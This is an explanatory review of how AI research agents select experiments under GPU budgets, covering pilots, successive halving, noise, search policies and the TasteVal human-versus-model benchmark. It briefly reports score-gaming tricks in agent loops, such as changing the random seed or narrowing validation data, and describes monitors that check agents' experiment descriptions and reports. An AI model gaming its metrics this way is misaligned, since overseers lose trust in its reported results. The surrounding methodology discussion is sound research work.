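# How well AI research agents choose experiments under compute budgets

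## What does choosing experiments well mean when compute is limited?

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that proposes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps. In machine learning, an experiment usually means training a model after changing something, such as the data or learning rate, and measuring how well it performs. The agent describes the experiment, writes the code or has another program write it, reads the result and decides what to try next. The scaffold is the software that gives the language model tools, memory and a loop to work in. A run is one execution of an experiment, and an attempt at a task may contain many runs.

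These steps need very different amounts of computing time. A language model can write a candidate experiment in minutes, but the training job that would test it can occupy a GPU, the kind of processor used to train models, for hours or days. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Research Preference Models* that an agent can therefore propose far more candidates than it can run, so its progress depends on which ones it picks. Adding agents makes the problem worse, because it increases the number of proposals without adding GPUs. According to OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, although people still set the research priorities.

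*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose experiments, illustrates the range of possible experiments with a sample task that was kept out of the benchmark itself. The agent must select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed script then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error, with every language counting equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. An agent could filter out spam, change the balance between languages, reorder the documents, change the learning rate, or do several of these at once. In the paper's worked example, the first experiment is a baseline for later runs to improve on. It gives each language an equal share and filters nothing, which means going through the Zulu text more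 than four times.

### Three budgets

A compute budget is the processor time an agent may use for experiments, measured in GPU hours. It is separate from limits on elapsed time and on the tokens the language model generates while reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn allow each attempt 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and 120 hours of elapsed time. They count GPU time only while the processor is busy, and they do not count the agent's own tokens. An agent can therefore reason at length between runs without using GPU hours, though it still uses elapsed time.

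Other set-ups define the budget differently. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), each agent had to balance its tokens, its external compute and its deadline, and could check all three at any time. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that train other models, has one budget for generating data, training candidates and evaluating them. Each call reports how much of the budget it used and the agent can look up what remains, so deciding how to use the budget becomes part of the research problem. These differences matter when comparing results. An agent that uses many tokens to avoid one bad training run may look wasteful when tokens count towards the budget, even though it looks efficient when they don't.

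Forty GPU hours can also mean either one GPU working for 40 hours (serial compute) or 40 GPUs working for one hour (parallel compute). Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer attempt allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster allows only more experiments per round. An agent with a single GPU can use the first result to choose the second experiment, but an agent with 40 GPUs and one hour has to choose every experiment at the start.

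### Which runs are worth their cost

An informative run is one whose possible results would change what the agent does next. In the earlier Zulu example, an agent might test a selection that repeats the Zulu text twice instead of four or five times. The run is informative if a lower error would lead the agent to give the freed tokens to other languages and a higher error would lead it to keep the equal shares. If the agent would keep the equal shares either way, the run would waste compute.

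Jaffe and Sherburn note that an agent that can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can save the compute for questions where the outcome is uncertain. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify an experiment, because many uncertain results wouldn't change the plan, and some would change it but take more compute than the possible improvement is worth. Some useful experiments don't involve training a model. Counting how much of the data pool is spam takes almost no GPU time and might settle whether filtering is worth a run.

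Every such choice trades off exploration, which means trying approaches whose worth is still unknown, against exploitation, which means working further on the best approach so far. The standard mathematical model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and must decide which arm to pull next. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish two versions of the game. In one, the player wants the highest total winnings, so every pull of a poor arm lowers the result. In the other, only the arm the player recommends at the end counts, so pulling a poor arm does no harm beyond using up a pull. They warn that a strategy suited to the first version may not suit the second.

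Research on a scored task is closer to the second version, since a failed run doesn't hurt the final submission. This is a reason for an agent to explore more than it would by always improving its current best method. It still needs to leave some GPU hours for tuning, because a promising method usually needs some tuning before its results show how good it is.

### Pilot runs

A pilot run is a small version of an experiment that uses less compute and helps decide whether the full version is worth running. Suppose an agent has 40 GPU hours and eight candidate methods, exactly one of which works. A full run takes 8 GPU hours and shows whether one candidate works. The agent has enough compute for five full runs, so if it picks candidates at random, it has a 62.5% chance of finding the one that works.

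Now suppose the agent first runs a one-hour pilot of each candidate. The pilots use 8 hours, and the remaining 32 are enough for full runs of the four candidates with the best pilot results. If the pilots place the good candidate in the top half 90% of the time, the agent finds it 90% of the time. If the pilots carry no information, the top half is a random half, so the agent finds the good candidate 50% of the time and has wasted 8 hours that could have gone to a fifth full run.

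Pilots beat running no pilots only if they put the good candidate in the top half more than 62.5% of the time. Their length also matters, because two-hour pilots would leave time for only three full runs, and the good candidate would then have to rank in the top three. Running experiments one at a time also saves compute. An agent that skips pilots and runs its five picks in sequence can stop at the first success, so it uses 30 of its 40 hours on average, whereas running all five at once on five GPUs would use all 40.

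Real pilots often exceed the break-even accuracy. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained language models of many sizes on 25 text collections. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for billion-parameter models in about 80% of comparisons. If the noise in pilot scores is normally distributed and equal in size across candidates, 80% accuracy on pairs gives roughly an 86% chance of ranking the one good candidate among eight in the top half. Under the same assumption, pilots break even at about 60% accuracy on pairs. However, the toy example has one clear winner, and real candidates may be closer in quality.

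Longer pilots are more reliable, but the gain shrinks quickly. Foster and colleagues had an agent run pilots on pairs of candidate solutions and measured how often the one chosen led to the better final result. Accuracy was 78.5% with five minutes of pilot time, 82.8% with thirty minutes and 84.0% with four hours. All three figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed near-ties from the test set. They chose five-minute pilots because pilot time came out of the same budget as the main search.

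Some pilot experiments mislead no matter how often they are repeated. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original corpus did better at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, which a team training the full model would look for, so a pilot that holds the rate fixed doesn't show which dataset is better when each is used at its best rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues proposed training the small models at a very low learning rate instead. The small models' ranking of 23 datasets then had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned billion-parameter models.

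A pilot experiment can also be too small to predict results at larger scale. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that the choice of training data generally affects small and large models similarly, even when their compute differs by a factor of 175. But it also reports settings where a much smaller model's predictions correlate poorly with the large model's.

### Successive halving

An agent can narrow its candidates over several rounds instead of making a single cut between pilots and full runs. Successive halving gives many candidates a little compute, keeps the best half, gives those more compute, and repeats until one is left. Karnin and colleagues proposed the method in 2013 for bandit problems, and Jamieson and Talwalkar applied it to training runs. In their version, each "arm" is a setting of the hyperparameters (choices, such as learning rate, made before training), and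 each "pull" is a stretch of training.

With eight candidates there are three rounds, each with an equal share of the budget. If the budget is 24 GPU hours, the first round gives all eight candidates one hour each. The best four get two more hours each, and the best two of those get four more each. The winner has trained for seven hours, just short of a full run in the earlier example, while the four candidates dropped after the first round have used only one hour each. Jamieson and Talwalkar found that the method typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than the baselines.

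All of this depends on how early in training a candidate's quality shows. If two candidates' final errors differ by some gap, their current errors are sure to rank them correctly once each is within half that gap of its final value. Candidates that learn slowly, or that end up close together, need more compute to tell apart, and a method that starts badly and finishes well may be dropped at the first cut. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) point out that, for a fixed budget, it is unclear beforehand whether to train many candidates briefly or a few for longer. Their algorithm hedges by running successive halving several times with different numbers of candidates.

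Research agents face a more open-ended problem than the one these algorithms solve. Successive halving starts from a list of candidates, whereas an agent can write a new candidate after seeing why the last one failed. The agent's options may also differ in kind, which makes it hard to compare them by their results after an hour of training each.

### Noise and hidden scores

Even a full run gives an imperfect answer. Training starts from random values and usually processes the data in random order, so two runs of the same experiment end with slightly different scores. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) defines this seed noise as the run-to-run variability that a real gain must exceed. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, the accuracy of their billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across repeated runs on most tasks.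 With that much noise, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points even when the datasets are equally good, so an agent that treats a 2-point gain as a discovery will often be wrong.

Repeating runs reduces the problem but leaves less compute for new candidates. In the example above, an agent that ran every candidate twice could test two of them instead of five. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of agents build on a shared best solution, repeats only the less certain results. It accepts an improvement outright if the gain exceeds twice the measured noise. It reruns smaller improvements with a second random seed and accepts them only if both runs beat the current best. Wrongly accepting a candidate would be harmful in this system because every later comparison would start from the wrong baseline.

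Agents can also overestimate their results by choosing the best of many scores. Benchmarks therefore commonly use two sets of held-out data. The agent sees its score on the validation set and uses it to guide its work, while its score on the test set stays hidden and decides the final result. Jaffe and Sherburn score every submission on both sets and show the agent only the validation score. If an agent has twenty equally good submissions whose validation scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be nearly two standard deviations above their true level. Any part of that margin that came from luck with the validation data will disappear on the test set.

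### Research taste

Researchers call the skill behind these decisions research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The first of these abilities is problem selection. The other two make up experimental taste, which applies once the problem is given. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction, comparing strategic taste to picking a mountain and tactical taste to choosing how to climb it.

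Other papers define "taste" differently, which makes their results hard to compare. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it includes judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge between pairs of research proposals, and notes that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time or resources. An agent might do well on that test and still waste its GPU hours on repetitive runs, or the reverse.

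Taste matters under a compute budget because it works like additional compute. Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI and exploration, says that doubling compute doubles the number of experiments, while doubling taste means proposing and running useful experiments twice as often. Jaffe and Sherburn measure this with the compute multiplier, which is the compute a human expert needs to reach a score divided by the compute the agent needs. In the pilot example, an agent picking at random would need about 58 GPU hours for a 90% chance of finding the good candidate, but with reliable pilots it has the same chance in 40 hours. If the pilots are uninformative, 40 hours gives it only the chance it would have from 32 hours of random picking.

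The two factors are not fully separate, though. *Research is exploration* treats taste as a feel for which experiments will yield valuable information, and argues that it comes from experience of experiments, including experience passed on through textbooks and interviews with experts. On that view, a researcher who is short of compute runs fewer experiments and so has fewer chances to learn which ones are informative.

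## How do research agents decide what to run next?

Research agents usually split the choice of the next experiment between a language model and ordinary code. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, the paper behind an agent called AIRA, divides the process into a search policy, which picks an earlier solution to build on, and operators, which turn it into a new one, for example by fixing a bug or adding an improvement. In most systems, the search policy is a short piece of code and the operators are prompts to the model. *Rehearse* (2026) points out that such policies rely mostly on results from experiments the agent has already run. Foster and colleagues tried to address this by adding to AIRA a model that predicts which candidates are worth a full run.

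Suppose an agent is improving an image classifier and has reached 75% accuracy with a new loss function (the quantity that training minimizes). It then tries a new architecture, which scores 74% but would score 80% with a better learning rate. Whether the agent ever learns this depends on its selection rule.

### Autoresearch

The simplest rule comes from *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small open-source project. An agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures the model's error on held-out text. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise, it restores the previous version. One GPU runs about 12 experiments an hour this way.

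Karpathy's set-up fixes the run length, the metric and the acceptance rule, and puts the evaluation code in a file that the agent must not edit. The model chooses the edit, which can change anything from the architecture to the batch size. A language model can read papers and form a hypothesis about what will help, whereas AutoML systems, older software that automates this kind of tuning, tend to pick changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that critics nonetheless saw little in the set-up beyond AutoML.

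According to Kahn, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in one two-day attempt and found 20 improvements. Together, these improvements made a larger model train 11% faster. But a rule that keeps every apparent improvement also keeps lucky runs. If none of the 700 edits had any effect and scores differed only by seed noise, the agent would record about six new best scores on average. It found more than three times that many, and the edits also helped on a different model, so much of the gain was probably real. Some of the 20 edits may still have been lucky.

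In the classifier example, autoresearch discards the new architecture after one run. It cannot accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. The five-minute limit also biases it against methods that learn slowly but finish well. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of a similar loop, reports that the rule also affects which hypotheses the agent proposes next. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes how such loops can narrow to a few kinds of small edit. An agent can also improve its score without improving the method. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing the random seed and narrowing the validation data as known tricks in loops with a single score.

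### AIDE

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, keep every solution in a tree, where each branch leads from a program to a modified version of it. Fixed code then applies three rules in order:

1. If the agent has not yet written the planned number of first drafts, it writes another from scratch.
2. If a program has crashed and has not used up its repair attempts, the agent debugs it.
3. Otherwise the agent improves the best working program.

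The model writes the code in all three cases. When improving a program, it may make only one change, such as switching the optimizer, so that the score shows the effect of that change. It sees only a summary of earlier attempts and their scores.

The first drafts keep AIDE from depending on a single idea. After that, it behaves much like autoresearch. The 74% architecture stays in the tree, but the code keeps selecting the 75% version to improve, so AIDE returns to the architecture only if the model proposes it again. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy policy can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. On a task about solving programming problems in Rust, AIDE tended to repeat local patches when it needed a new strategy.

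Under this rule, a falsely high score does more damage than a low one. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) note in *AIRA2* that bugs can inflate validation scores and that a lucky data split can favour a worse solution. AIDE's code would then use the flawed program as the parent of every later improvement until another program beat its score.

### AI Scientist-v2

The AI Scientist-v2 (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) takes a project from an idea to a written paper. It divides its experiments into four stages: build a working prototype, tune its hyperparameters, carry out the main research, and run ablations, which remove parts of the method to see how much each contributes. Each stage grows its own tree and passes one program to the next. The first stage ends when the prototype runs, the second when training is stable on at least two datasets, and the last two when their compute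 runs out.

Within a stage, the agent works on several programs in parallel. With a preset probability, the code selects a crashed program for repair. Otherwise, a language model chooses a working program based on its score, training curves and plots. This is called best-first search. In the classifier example, the model could pick the 74% architecture if its curve showed it was still improving, but a good-looking plot could also mislead the model. The system also records which hyperparameters it has tried, so it doesn't test them twice, and repeats each stage's best experiment with different seeds.

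Working in stages also has risks. If a promising program isn't selected at the end of stage one, the system never returns to it. Tuning comes before the main research, so a new method starts with settings that suited the prototype. If the main experiments finish well before their time limit, the system suggests making them more complex, which is unwise when GPU hours are scarce.

### AIRA and OpenEvolve

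AIRA's tree search is designed to return to solutions that are not the best so far. In the version tested in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares research agents, the code moves down the tree using a rule called UCT, which scores each branch by its average result plus a bonus for having had few visits. In the usual formula the bonus is c × √(ln N / n), where N counts visits to the parent, n counts visits to the branch, and c sets how much exploration matters. After each selection the model writes several new versions, and their results update the averages along the path.

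UCT would soon try the architecture again. If the next change to the 75% program scored 72%, that branch's average would fall to 73.5%, below the architecture's 74%, and the architecture would also have the larger bonus. But averaging is a drawback when only the final submission counts, because a branch with one excellent result and many failures can rank below a uniformly mediocre one. UCT also needs many visits before its averages are reliable, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent that waits for each result on one GPU can evaluate only 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks.

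*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* compared greedy, tree and evolutionary policies on Kaggle competitions. With fixed operators, the more advanced policies were not significantly better than greedy search, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that noisy evaluation complicates this result. The Kaggle study also found that choosing the final submission by its hidden test score would have raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. So the agents had often found better solutions than those they submitted.

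For AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the tree with a population of solutions. Code ranks the N solutions and picks each as a parent with probability proportional to (N − rank + 1)^(1/T). If the population held only the two classifier programs, the lower-ranked one, the architecture, would be picked a third of the time at T = 1 and a fifth of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy. AIRA2 beat the strongest earlier agent on 30 Kaggle tasks, but it also used eight GPUs in parallel, a new evaluation procedure and more flexible operators, so its lead is only weak evidence that the selection rule helped.

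OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, makes diversity an explicit goal. It divides its programs among several "islands". Each island sorts its programs into a grid of 25 cells by length and by how much their text differs, and each cell keeps only its best program. The code selects parent programs, and the model writes new versions of them. 70% of parents come from an archive of the best programs overall, 20% are chosen at random from the island, and 10% are chosen from the island's programs, favouring the better ones. Neighbouring islands exchange their top programs from time to time.

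The 74% architecture would survive here if it landed in a different cell from the 75% program. But length and textual difference are crude measures of an idea, so two versions of one method can land in separate cells and two unrelated methods can compete for the same one. The grid can also leave few experiments for each cell when the budget is small, since 100 experiments on a single island would average four per cell.

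### Agents that decide for themselves

A free-form agent has no search policy in code. It reads the task, runs commands, looks at the output and decides what to do next, including when to stop. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex work this way. A free-form agent could notice that the learning rate looked wrong and run a short test before judging the architecture. It could also analyse the data or read a log without training anything.

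However, nothing forces a free-form agent to return to its best version or use its whole budget. Jiang and colleagues add that the agent's growing history eventually fills the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested agents running GPT-4o on 75 Kaggle competitions. AIDE won medals in 8.7% of them, while the free-form agents OpenHands and MLAB won medals in 4.4% and 0.8%. These two tended to stop early or struggle with repeated refinement.

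A fixed schedule can also determine part of the decision. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) replayed recorded experiments on recommender systems and let agents choose up to 20 of them. Under one policy, the agent chose both the type of experiment and the candidate. Under another, code rotated through the types and the agent chose only the candidate. The policy with the fixed rotation remained competitive. The agents could choose only from experiments that earlier researchers and agents had run, so poor choices may have been rarer than in new research.

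### Six strategies on the same model

These systems normally differ in their models, code editors and evaluation methods as well as their selection rules. Zou and colleagues removed most of those differences by running six agents with the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and evaluation software. Each agent attempted 18 machine-learning tasks three times, for 324 attempts in total. One of the six, AI Scientist-v1, writes a batch of ideas at the start and tests each one without using results from the others.

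Each task starts from working code for an established method, in areas such as privacy, fairness and learning from few labels. An agent has 100 steps, each a single run of the task's validation command. The program with the best validation score then goes to a hidden test. The researchers report the improvement over the starting code as a share of the metric's full range, and count any decline as zero. For example, on a task about training across many separate clients, autoresearch scored 0.277 by raising accuracy about 28 percentage points from a baseline of 45%.

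The table shows each agent's average improvement and the share of head-to-head comparisons it won. It also separates the nine tasks where improvements were plentiful from the nine where they were rare. The researchers built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, after seeing the first results.

| Agent | All 18 tasks | Comparisons won | Plentiful improvements | Rare improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
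| AdaptiveSearch | 0.208 | 58.6% | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0.193 | 56.2% | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 56.2% | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 49.4% | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 52.8% | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| AI Scientist-v1 | 0.132 | 40.4% | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 28.4% | 0.219 | 0.044 |

The simplest rule therefore matched the most elaborate one. However, the averages depend heavily on a few tasks. On one privacy task, autoresearch improved the score by 0.575 and OpenEvolve by only 0.032. That task accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap between their averages, and without it OpenEvolve's average matches AIDE's. OpenEvolve also won more head-to-head comparisons than AIDE. The evidence that autoresearch and AI Scientist-v2 did better than AIRA is firmer, because they led it on both average improvement and head-to-head comparisons.

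Zou and colleagues explain the near-tie at the top by how common improvements are. A greedy agent makes quick progress on tasks where many small edits help but gets stuck where few do, and on those harder tasks autoresearch fell from first of seven to sixth. But the researchers sorted the tasks by how readily the agents had improved them, so the split partly reflects the results it is meant to explain. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) offers another reason a greedy rule may be enough. When a language model tuned a standard prediction method, its proposals ended up in the same narrow range whichever acceptance rule the researchers used. A rule that sometimes accepts worse results can't help much if the model never proposes anything very different. That study had only three attempts per condition.

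AdaptiveSearch starts as autoresearch and branches out if progress stalls. If the best score has risen by no more than 2.5% of the metric's range over 50 steps, it splits the remaining budget among up to three branches, each of which must begin with a different kind of method. The switch can come only after step 51, so three branches would get at most about 16 steps each. Its lead over the other agents is small, and the researchers tested it on the same tasks that had suggested the idea. They also based some of its later guidance on how far the earlier agents had moved on each task, which wouldn't be available for a new task.

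The six agents in this test differ from the originals. AI Scientist-v2 took the program with the best score instead of using a model to choose. Autoresearch ran as ordinary code instead of as written instructions to a coding agent. The researchers also removed repeated runs with different seeds within a step, which may have hurt agents that relied on them to detect noise.

### Which search behaviour went with better results

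Zou and colleagues also recorded twelve process metrics for each attempt. Four describe how the agent explored. A separate model turned each version of the code into a list of numbers representing its structure, so that the researchers could measure distances between versions:

- **Reach** is the largest distance from the starting code.
- **Spread** is the average distance from the centre of all versions tried.
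- **Uniqueness** is the number of distinct groups of solutions per valid step.
- **Effective dimension** measures how many directions the search took. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 4 if it is equal along four.

Four more metrics cover timing: the first step that beat the baseline, the step that found the best result, the share of the gain that came in the second half, and the best score so far, averaged over all 100 steps. The rest are the gap between validation and test results, the share of steps that gave a valid result, the tokens used and the elapsed time.

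Across all attempts, the average best score over time had by far the strongest correlation with the final test result, at 0.78 on a scale from −1 to 1. Much of this is expected because an agent that ends with a high score has usually had a fairly high one for some time. Better results also went with an earlier first improvement (−0.29), greater reach (0.12) and fewer directions (−0.14). Uniqueness and token use had almost no correlation with the result.

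Zou and colleagues conclude that good agents make progress early and search far from the baseline in a focused way, but the evidence for the claim about search is weak. The correlations for reach and effective dimension are tiny, and neither is statistically significant within the nine easier tasks or within the nine harder ones. The early-progress result holds only on the easier tasks, where the correlation is −0.44. On the harder tasks it is 0.02, and attempts that made more of their gains in the second half tended to do better. The pooled figure is therefore not a good reason for an agent to give up on a hard task when it has found nothing by step 20.

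An earlier version of the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), tested three agents on eight tasks and found, by contrast, that broad exploration went with better results. But the agent that followed one line of work was Claude Code, a commercial coding tool, so it differed from the others in more than strategy. The researchers also kept each agent's best test result from three rounds, which rewards agents whose results vary a lot. The 2026 comparison is better controlled, although its results also depend on the model. When Zou and colleagues gave autoresearch different models, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the best final results, Claude Opus 4.6 reached its best results earliest, and GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens but made its gains late.

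### What counting steps hides

A budget of 100 steps doesn't measure compute, because a run that crashes after ten seconds counts as one step, and so does a run that trains until it times out. The benchmark is limited to tasks whose validation runs take at most 40 minutes on one GPU, but the agents could still propose slower or faster experiments within the time limit.

Under the benchmark's step budget, agents have no reason to run pilots, since a five-minute test uses as many steps as a full run and gives less information. Stopping a bad run early doesn't save steps either, so the benchmark can't reward agents for piloting or for early stopping.

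Comparing agents by steps rather than time may also affect the ranking. AI Scientist-v2 took an average of 32.5 hours per attempt, and AIDE took 27.4. If AI Scientist-v2 had stopped when AIDE did, it would have completed about 84 of its 100 steps, and an unusually large share of its gains come late. It also had the lowest share of valid steps, at 73%, and a failed step could have taken seconds or most of an hour. Elapsed time includes waiting for the language model, so these figures don't show how many GPU hours each agent used.

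### Does the ranking hold elsewhere?

*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) limited elapsed time instead of steps. Four agents, all using the model Qwen3.8 Flash, had 12 hours for each of 15 medical prediction tasks on a machine with eight processor threads. They attempted each task three times. Slow experiments left less time for others, so this limit is closer to a real compute budget than a step limit is, although models of patient records take little compute to train. The paper scales scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative prediction and 1 is perfect.

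Autoresearch scored 0.518, Codex, working free-form, scored 0.517, AIDE scored 0.474, and AI Scientist-v2 scored 0.355. Simple baseline models, which the researchers trained without any search, scored 0.487. Autoresearch stayed at the top, but AI Scientist-v2 fell from first among the original six agents in FML-bench to last of four. Part of that fall was unrelated to how it chose experiments, because 12 of its 45 attempts counted as zero for submitting an invalid file. Without those attempts it would have scored 0.467, close to AIDE but below the baseline models.

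The comparison between autoresearch and Codex is the most informative, because autoresearch here was Codex with instructions to change one thing at a time and keep only improvements. Those instructions made almost no difference to the average score, and Codex without them had a slightly better average rank across tasks. Their lead over AIDE is harder to interpret, because Codex also has its own tools for editing and debugging code. The weakness that free-form agents showed in the 2024 Kaggle tests did not appear here.

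The ranking also depends on what the score measures. Zhou and colleagues checked calibration, or how closely predicted risks matched how often the outcomes occurred, which the main score did not measure on most tasks. The average calibration error was 0.086 for Codex and 0.075 for autoresearch, compared with 0.027 for the baseline models. AI Scientist-v2 had the lowest error of the four agents, at 0.072. Much of the error came from attempts that submitted patients' relative ranks as probabilities, which does not affect a score based only on the order of patients. Adding calibration error to the stated objective of a diabetes task reduced the four agents' average error from 0.172 to 0.016, and they still distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients about as well.

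## How do agents compare with human experts given the same GPU hours?

TasteVal, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026, provides the most direct evidence on whether agents choose experiments as well as human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 language models and 24 experts the same research problems and the same budget of 40 GPU hours, and used a single coding agent to run everyone's experiments. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best experts to reach the same scores.

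### Separating judgment from coding

Most tests of research agents are end-to-end, meaning the agent both chooses the experiments and writes the code for them. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a test of this kind built from five published papers. It keeps each paper's data, evaluation code and baselines but removes its proposed method. The agent must then form its own hypothesis, run experiments and try to beat strong human baselines. An agent may fail such a test because its idea was poor or because it wrote faulty code for a good idea.

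Suppose one agent picks a useful experiment 60% of the time but writes working code only half the time, while another picks a useful experiment 30% of the time and always writes working code. They would look equally good, because each gets a useful result from 30% of its experiments. Fixing the coding errors would double the first agent's useful results but wouldn't help the second. Coding errors also use up the compute budget, since a bug found after six hours of training wastes as much compute as a bad experiment run for the same time.

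The proposal-judging test by Baig and colleagues involves no experiments, so coding ability doesn't affect the score. An answer counts as correct if it matches the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. On the test's 92 pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimate that human researchers agree with the same answers 77% of the time. However, because this kind of test treats expert opinion as the truth, a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

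Jaffe and Sherburn run the experiments but divide the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, decides what to try and interprets the results. The Coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8 working in Claude Code, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, differences in score should mostly reflect differences in judgment.

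The split works only if the Coder makes no research decisions. In the sample task about choosing multilingual training text, the Researcher's first description specifies each language's share, the order of the documents, what to do when a language runs out of text, and which figures to report. The Coder must follow the description exactly. If something important is missing, it marks the experiment as failed and explains what was unclear. It reports the measurements without explaining them or suggesting what to try next.

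Another model, the experiment monitor, reads every description before the Coder sees it. It rejects descriptions that dictate the code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Its verdicts matched the researchers' own on all 30 trial descriptions. A rejection uses no GPU hours, and the Researcher can revise the description and resubmit it. A second monitor checks the Coder's reports for hidden test scores and research advice.

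The Researcher works on one experiment at a time. While an experiment runs, the Researcher can search the web, study the data, watch the training curves, or cancel the experiment. It cannot see the Coder's code, but it can ask about progress through the Liaison, a model that reads the Coder's activity log. The rules require the Researcher to use the whole GPU budget, so it cannot save compute by stopping early.

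### The tasks and the experts

The benchmark has eight tasks, each with a fixed goal and a numerical score. Every task passed three reviews before any expert attempted it. The researchers first checked the written specification, then looked for faults in trial attempts by agents. Finally, a person tried to exploit the task's scoring code, then solved the task properly.

Each model attempted every task six times, for 48 attempts per model. The 24 experts made one attempt each, with at least two experts on every task. They had the same limits on GPU hours and elapsed time as the models, and worked without AI help apart from the Coder and the Liaison. The Coder was not told whether a person or a model had written an experiment. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and the median model attempt took 48 hours. No expert ran out of time.

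The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, chosen from an average of three experts. The models' results reflect all six attempts, not just the best one, so in this respect the comparison favours the experts.

### Two multipliers

An agent that takes 20 GPU hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. The calculation takes the best score of whichever one finished behind and measures how early the other reached it. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means that the experts needed about 7% of its compute, or just under three GPU hours, to match its final score.

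The performance multiplier measures only the quality of the final submission, not speed. It puts the test score on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. Suppose the naive solution to a prediction task has an error of 5.0, the expert reduces it to 4.0, and the agent reduces it to 3.9. The agent has made 110% of the expert's improvement, so its performance multiplier is 1.1.

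Comparing compute directly works only if the agent and the expert are fairly close in ability. If an agent's final score is worse than the expert's first submission, the method can't distinguish a weak agent from a very weak one. If the agent is far ahead, the method measures only how quickly it passed the expert, not how far ahead it finished. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three reference points: GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then convert the result using models that can be measured against two references.

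For example, suppose a model has a multiplier of 0.6 against the experts and 0.4 against Opus 5.0. Dividing 0.6 by 0.4 suggests that the Opus 5.0 reference is 1.5 times as compute-efficient as the experts. A newer model with a multiplier of 1.6 against Opus 5.0 would then get 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 against the experts. The headline figure for Opus 5.5 comes from this kind of conversion. The researchers assume that the ratio between two references is the same at every score level, though they estimate it separately for each task.

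### What the comparison found

The table shows the experts and some of the models, with each model at the highest reasoning setting the researchers tested in the standard set-up.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
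| Human experts (best per task) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.24–1.11 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

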